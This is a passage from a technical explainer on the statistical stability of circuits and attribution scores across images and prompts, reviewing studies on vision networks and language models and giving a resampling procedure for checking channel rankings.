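The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate on every dataset. But like several of the pathway tests, this test applies each circuit only to images with the label it was built for. The circuits' 94 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-A, where the full network gets 7 per cent, could therefore come partly from a bias towards that label.

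The ImageNet-O result strengthens this suspicion. According to the paper, these images show objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, so no label the network can give is correct. So the 98 per cent is presumably the share of images that the circuits wrongly assigned to their own class.

Another weakness of the ImageNet figures is that the 50 test images were also used to choose the channels. The gains also depend on the score, and were largest with relevance, the default in the table. When the researchers ranked channels by activation instead, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet only from 80 to 82 per cent. On a vision transformer, certified and baseline circuits differed by at most about 2 points.

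Part of the improvement comes from combining many runs. A majority vote, which keeps every channel selected in more than half of the same 1,000 subsets, did better than the baseline but clearly worse than the 95 per cent threshold. For the class "digital watch", the channels that the stricter rule dropped often responded to hands and wrists, and Anani and colleagues regard such channels as spurious. But the rule could also drop a channel that supports a rare strategy, because some random subsets contain few images on which the model uses that strategy.

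Repeating the whole procedure 40 times with new random deletions gave nearly identical circuits, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.97. This shows that 1,000 runs are enough, but not that 50 images are enough, since every repetition used the same 50 images.

The experiments with stronger guarantees show more clearly how many images are needed. To guarantee stability against 11 changes, the method must delete 95 per cent of the images in each run. With 50 images per class, this leaves two or three, and both accuracy and the number of channels with a clear decision fell sharply. With 500 images, it leaves about 25; accuracy held steady, and the method abstained on fewer than 30 per cent of the channels. With 1,000 images, even a guarantee against 59 changes, which leaves about ten images per run, gave circuits that beat the baseline on all five datasets. About ten images per run therefore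 seem enough to find a stable core of channels in this network, but two or three are not.

### Repeated searches in vision transformers

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for important connections in two vision transformers and repeated the selection on different images. A connection is the contribution that one attention head or feed-forward block makes to the input of a later one.

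Their method pairs each image with a copy in which software has removed the object and filled in the background. It then replaces the connections' values one by one with their values on the copy. If replacing a connection's value barely changes the class's logit, the method leaves that connection out of the circuit. The remaining connections depend more on the object than on the background. On one of the two transformers, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections gave almost perfect accuracy on their own class.

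To measure stability, the researchers ran the search 20 times for each of ten ImageNet classes, using a different sample of 128 correctly classified images each time. About 34.5 per cent of connections appeared in at least 90 per cent of a class's runs. This is presumably a share of the connections found in at least one run, because the circuits are far too small for it to be a share of the whole network. Two runs for the same class typically had a Jaccard overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, which means that circuits of equal size would share 75 to 89 per cent of their connections.

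The connections found in every run were partly specific to the class. Dog breeds shared many more of them with each other than with unrelated classes. Connections from attention heads were the least reliable. Most of those leading to later attention layers or feed-forward blocks appeared in fewer than half of the runs.

Stability rose steadily as Żukowska and colleagues increased the sample from 8 images to 16, 32, 64 and 128. They interpret the remaining differences as redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. Their search could also magnify small sampling differences, because removing one connection changes how important the later ones appear. The two explanations are compatible, since slight differences between samples can determine which of two interchangeable connections the search keeps.

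The Spearman–Brown formula can't predict the overlap between these circuits, because it applies to averages of scores and the circuits come from a step-by-step search. But the experiment shows that even 128 images can leave a substantial part of a selection unstable.

### Checking a class ranking

None of these studies gives a number of images that suits every network, class and attribution method. But anyone with about 100 images of a class can check how stable a ranking is:

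1. **Set aside half of the images for testing.** Before looking at any scores, choose the layer, the logit, the attribution method, the aggregation rule and the number of top channels, $k$.

2. **Estimate $R$.** Score every channel on the 50 ranking images. Divide these images at random into two halves of $m=25$, average the scores in each half, and compute the correlation $r$ between the two sets of averages. Repeat this for many random divisions and take the mean of $r$. Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for $R$ gives
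$$R=\frac{r}{m-(m-1)r}$$
If $r$ is 0.86, $R$ is about 0.2, and the average over all 50 images should correlate with the class means at about 0.96. Report the rank correlation between the halves as well, since a few very large scores can dominate $r$.

3. **Resample the images.** Draw 50 images from the 50 ranking images with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Average their scores and record the top $k$ channels. Do this 1,000 times and report how often each channel makes the top $k$. A channel that appears in 990 of the samples has a secure place, while one that appears in 560 could easily drop out with different images. This takes little computing time, because the scores for each image need computing only once. By storing them, Anani and colleagues cut the time for 1,000 runs from about 17 minutes to 2.4 seconds.

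4. **Vary the number of images.** Repeat the resampling with 1, 5, 10 and 20 images at a time, and compare each top $k$ with the one from all 50. The result for one image shows how much of the class's list a single picture typically recovers.

5. **Test the channels on the held-out images.** Remove the channels that were in the top $k$ in, say, 95 per cent of the samples, and measure the drop in accuracy on the class's test images. Do the same for other classes, including similar ones, and for random sets of channels of the same size. If the class has visible subgroups, report the drop for each.

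Resampling can't make up for kinds of images that are missing from the collection. If all 100 photographs show ice bears on land, the water channel may never reach the top $k$, and the held-out images won't reveal the omission.

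## Do language models show the same gap between one input and many?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how importance scores vary between inputs to language models. A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and gives a logit to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Most language models are transformers, like the vision transformers described earlier, but they process text tokens instead of image patches. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and feed-forward blocks process each position separately. As before, a connection is what one head or block contributes to the input of a later one.

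In language models, heads, blocks, neurons and connections replace channels, and prompts that pose the same task replace images with the same label. Three tasks come up repeatedly. In *indirect object identification*, the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" with the name that appears only once. In *subject–verb agreement*, it chooses between a singular and a plural verb. In *greater-than*, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

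The parallel has limits. Researchers often generate a task's prompts from a few templates, so the prompts differ much less than photographs of Labradors do. The usual scores also compare a prompt with a carefully matched partner, which a photograph rarely has.

### Activation patching and edge attribution patching

*Activation patching* measures importance by swapping a value between two runs of the model. A clean prompt $x$ produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt $x'$ changes the detail that determines the answer, for example 1701 instead of 1741. After running the model on both, one runs it on the clean prompt again, but gives one component $e$ the activation it had in the corrupted run. If $M$ measures the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, the component's score is

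$$S_e(x,x')=M(x\mid e=e_{x'})-M(x)$$

A large negative score means the answer depended on the component. The method is an ablation that replaces the component's value with one from a matched input, instead of with zero or an average.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates this effect for every connection at once, because patching them one by one takes too many runs. For a connection from $u$ to $v$, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give the first-order estimate as

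$$S_e(x,x')\approx\big(z_u(x')-z_u(x)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_v M(x)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. Apart from the sign, this is activation times gradient with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, as integrated gradients do. Researchers usually average each connection's scores over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages as the task's circuit.

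### How much do the scores vary between prompts?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define a component's importance as its expected score over the distribution of prompt pairs:

$$\mu_e=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\big[S_e(x,x')\big]$$

A connection's mean score across prompts is the counterpart of a channel's average contribution, $\mu_k$. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the standard deviation of a connection's exact patching score across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

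The exact scores contain no approximation error, so their spread reflects real differences between prompts. Suppose a connection's scores follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is half the size of their mean, the score on a single prompt has the same sign as the mean about 98 per cent of the time, and averaging 25 prompts reduces the standard error to a tenth of the mean. If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, the sign matches 84 per cent of the time, and the same precision takes 100 prompts.

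These ratios don't determine repeatability, $R$, which also depends on how much the connections' means differ. They may also make EAP look noisier than it is. EAP scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact scores, but their ratio was higher because their means were smaller by an even larger factor.

Méloux and colleagues then tested how the variation affects the selected circuits. They drew 100 datasets by sampling prompts with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each one. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits. Llama-3.2-1B is a newer model from Meta, and the Instruct version was trained further to follow instructions.

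| Model | Greater-than | Indirect object | Subject–verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | not reported | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The average is 0.56. Some of this instability comes from the small size of the circuits. In a related experiment on the Instruct model, the circuits had between 3 and 33 connections. If two circuits have seven connections each and share six of them, their overlap is only 0.75. Many of the Llama circuits were also poor explanations. On the indirect-object and subject–verb tasks, they gave a different answer from the full model on 66 to 80 per cent of prompts. The greater-than circuits did so on only 21 per cent of prompts, but their overlap was still less than half.

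Average overlap was higher for datasets of newly generated prompts (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80). Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than the individual connections are to sampling. However, sampling with replacement should cause about as much variation as drawing new prompts, so the experiments probably differed in some other way. For example, Llama-3.2-1B's indirect-object circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts in the first experiment and 15 per cent in the second.

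The choice of aggregation rule could change most of a circuit's connections. For greater-than in the Instruct model, summing EAP-IG scores and using mean activations as replacements gave a circuit of 28 connections. Taking replacements from the corrupted prompts instead gave 16 connections, and the reported overlap implies that all of them were among the 28. Also replacing the sum with a median gave ten connections, only three of them among the 28. Yet all three circuits agreed with the full model on about 80 per cent of prompts. A few very large scores can dominate a sum, as one image's score did for channel A in the earlier example, but they have little effect on a median.

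Part of the instability comes from the way EAP-IG computes scores. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) replaces its formula with conductance, computed by the step-by-step method of Shrikumar and colleagues. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, which can give the wrong result when the activation changes unevenly along the path. Suppose a unit's activation $y$ stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 1, and its effect on the output is $y^2$. Conductance gives the true effect, which is 1. The average gradient is 0.5, so EAP-IG gives 0.5 and would rank this unit below one with a steady effect of 0.8.

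Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts per task and compared the circuits from each set. Circuits chosen by conductance overlapped across sets about as much as those chosen by EAP-IG, and often more. This result is relevant to image channels too, because the correction works for any path from a baseline to an input.

### Does averaging make circuits fail on individual prompts?

A circuit that works well on average can do badly on some prompts. Wu and colleagues found that quality still varied greatly when they built a separate circuit of fixed size for each prompt. This suggests that the variation isn't only due to average scores leaving out connections that a particular prompt needs.

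They measured quality by comparing how much the output metric changes between the corrupted and clean prompts in the circuit, $Q_{\text{circuit}}$, and in the full model, $Q_{\text{full}}$:

$$U=\left|\,1-\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\,\right|$$

A perfect circuit has an *unfaithfulness* $U$ of 0. With about 826 connections per circuit in GPT-2 small, most prompts in one template had a low $U$, but one had a $U$ of about 20. That prompt's $U$ was 0.27 with 31 connections but rose to around 80 in some larger circuits.

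The extreme values of $U$ came mainly from dividing by a small number. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, the difference is 0.05 and $U$ is 5. If the changes are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is four times as large, but $U$ is only 0.25. Across prompts, when the full model's change was small, $U$ tended to be higher and the undivided difference lower.

Another factor is that weak connections outside the circuit account for a larger share of the total on prompts with a small change in output. This happens because the strongest connections contribute much more than usual when the change is large, while weaker ones contribute only slightly more.

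This limits what one can conclude from the variation that Méloux and colleagues found, but doesn't contradict it. They measured how scores and selected connections change, while Wu and colleagues measured how well a circuit reproduces each output. A connection's score can vary a lot between prompts even if the same few connections are sufficient for all of them. Within a template, Wu and colleagues found that the circuits of individual prompts were mostly very similar, so averaging could not distort them much. Small denominators cause the same problem here as when one divides an image's channel scores by their signed total.

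### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts formed two groups according to their templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups, much as one would expect if a model used two strategies to recognize an image class. Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small uses redundant algorithms for the same task, and that a circuit covering every template may be unattainable.

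Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show why low overlap is not enough to establish this. In their copying task, a sequence such as A B C D appears early in the prompt, A B C appears again at the end, and the model must answer D. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

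Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the core of connections found in all five conditions. They added the connections found in only one condition, then measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others. *Transfer efficiency* is the average rise on the other conditions divided by the rise on the original one. A value near 100 per cent means that the added connections help the other conditions about as much, on average, as the original one.

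They also checked that the test could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components.

| Experiment | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
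|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, five Pythia models | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.76 | 81 to 97% |
| Two rules, six small transformers | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

The contrast is strong evidence that the frequency bands share a mechanism. In the four larger Pythia models, adding the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that the core alone lacked. Repeated searches within a band also found different circuits that performed similarly. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three searches, yet the circuits were about as accurate on one another's test prompts as on their own.

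However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable between bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1 per cent accurate on more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller size of the circuits from the more common bands. The difference mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement. They built each circuit from 1,050 prompts, so the study doesn't show whether a circuit from one prompt would transfer.

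Wu and colleagues did not run this kind of systematic transfer test between templates. They report one case in which patching a circuit taken from one prompt made singular verbs more likely on another, although the patch was meant to encourage plural verbs. Their template groups may therefore use different algorithms, but the low overlap alone doesn't prove it.

When attribution scores select different channels for two Labrador photographs, the network may be using two strategies, or the channels may be interchangeable. To find out which, one would likewise have to test each photograph's channels on the other photograph.

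A preservation test can be too lenient if it preserves more than the method selected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing connections of the components in the core, instead of only the selected connections, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. A preservation test on an image network has the same problem if it keeps a channel's whole output, including effects on later channels that may not have mattered for the original image.

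### Consistency within a task and specificity between tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) make the two comparisons that image studies need, within a class and between classes. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10 per cent of units. A task's circuit consists of the units selected on at least half of its prompts. *Reuse* is the average share of a prompt's selected units that belong to this circuit.

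To measure specificity, they set each task's circuit to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on held-out prompts. The *specificity gap* is the drop from removing the task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing another task's circuit. They scored units with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation. The table gives the median reuse and the average gap.

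| Units | Score | Reuse within a task | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Prompts for the same task mostly use the same attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but so do prompts for different tasks. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Similarly, channel scores for two photographs can agree only because every photograph activates the same edge detectors.

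Individual neurons show the opposite pattern. Few recur from prompt to prompt, but removing those that do harms performance on their own task far more than on other tasks. In the smallest set of neurons Li and Subramani studied, a prompt's selection contains about 23,000 neurons, so 3.9 per cent of them would be about 900. As in the waterfall example, the shared group can matter a great deal even when the overlap is low.

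High reuse doesn't guarantee importance either. For Boolean logic, removing the shared heads and blocks did little more damage than removing random components of the same types. In one comparison, the scoring method also affected the circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

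In the image networks of Xie and colleagues, the selected neurons were both moderately consistent within a class and partly specific to it, so the language model results don't mean that image channels must be only one or the other. GoogLeNet's 5,484 channels also fall between the language models' 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks and their neurons, which numbered at least 229,376.

### What does agreement across inputs predict?

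*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) links accuracy to how well connections' scores agree across types of problem. Sun scores each connection by its average ablation effect on one type of problem, then compares the scores for different types using Spearman's rank correlation. This avoids choosing a cut-off for which connections belong to the circuit.

The first experiment tested Google's Gemma-2-2b on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 types of problem. Linking types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from problems with a longer second number, although the order does not affect the sum. Reversing the order also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.4, all the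 types formed a single group, which suggests that they share some important connections.

Low agreement isn't always a fault. In phi-1.5, a small model, adding parentheses to logical expressions that contained only "not" changed the ranking of connections and lowered accuracy by 40 per cent, even though the parentheses didn't change the right answer. In expressions that also contained "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should process the two versions differently. The rankings also differed for these expressions, but accuracy was much more stable.

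Sun also divided sports questions into five random parts. When two larger models reasoned step by step before answering, their accuracy and the correlation between the parts increased. Because the parts were random, this correlation measures sampling variation, like the split-half check described earlier, and not agreement between different kinds of question.

Sun describes these results as preliminary, and they cover only a few tasks and models. They suggest testing image classes by comparing channel rankings between visible subgroups, such as ice bears on land and in the water, and checking whether large differences coincide with gaps in accuracy.

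### Token positions and paired prompts

A connection in a language model has a score at every token position, just as a channel has one at every position in an image. Let $g_{e,p}(x)$ be the score of connection $e$ at position $p$. Haklay and colleagues compared two ways of adding up its size over positions and prompts:

$$\sum_x\Big|\sum_p g_{e,p}(x)\Big|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_x\sum_p\big|g_{e,p}(x)\big|$$

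Suppose one connection scores 5 and −5 at two positions and another scores 1 and 1. Adding the scores and then taking the absolute value gives 0 and 2, while taking absolute values before adding gives 10 and 2. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, this order mattered much more than the sample of prompts. Switching between the two rules changed 17.1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of connections, and the rank correlation was 0.760. Using the same rule on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9 per cent, with a correlation of 0.985.

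A drawback of adding absolute values across positions is that many small effects can outweigh one large one. For example, a connection that scores 1 at each of ten positions ranks above one that scores 6 at a single position. Using the maximum over positions reverses that order. Switching to the maximum changed 17.5 per cent of the top 1 per cent of connections.

Both problems apply directly to channel scores, but the solution Haklay and colleagues propose is harder to transfer. They keep a separate score for each position, which works for the greater-than task because every prompt has the same length and each position has the same role in all of them. For prompts of varying length, they label stretches of text by role, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each stretch. The equivalent for photographs would be to label the dog's head, its legs and the background in every image.

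Ignoring position can also make circuits look more interchangeable than they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept or removed each connection at every position at once, so their transfer test could miss differences between bands that use the same connection at different positions.

A larger obstacle to applying the numbers to images is that they depend on paired prompts. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the model's token representations, and the selected circuit changed with the strength of the noise. Scores for image channels usually use a baseline of zero or an average instead, so the variation between prompt pairs can't be used to estimate the variation between photographs.

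In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank a model's parts without using pairs. They average the gradients of the task's loss over paraphrases of each prompt, then look for directions that recur across prompts. A part scores highly if it contributes strongly to these directions and the gradients in its layer are consistent from prompt to prompt. On two small language models, these rankings performed about as well as EAP-based ones or better. An image version could average over slightly altered copies of each photograph, but it would rank a channel by the gradients of its weights rather than by its contribution to the logit.
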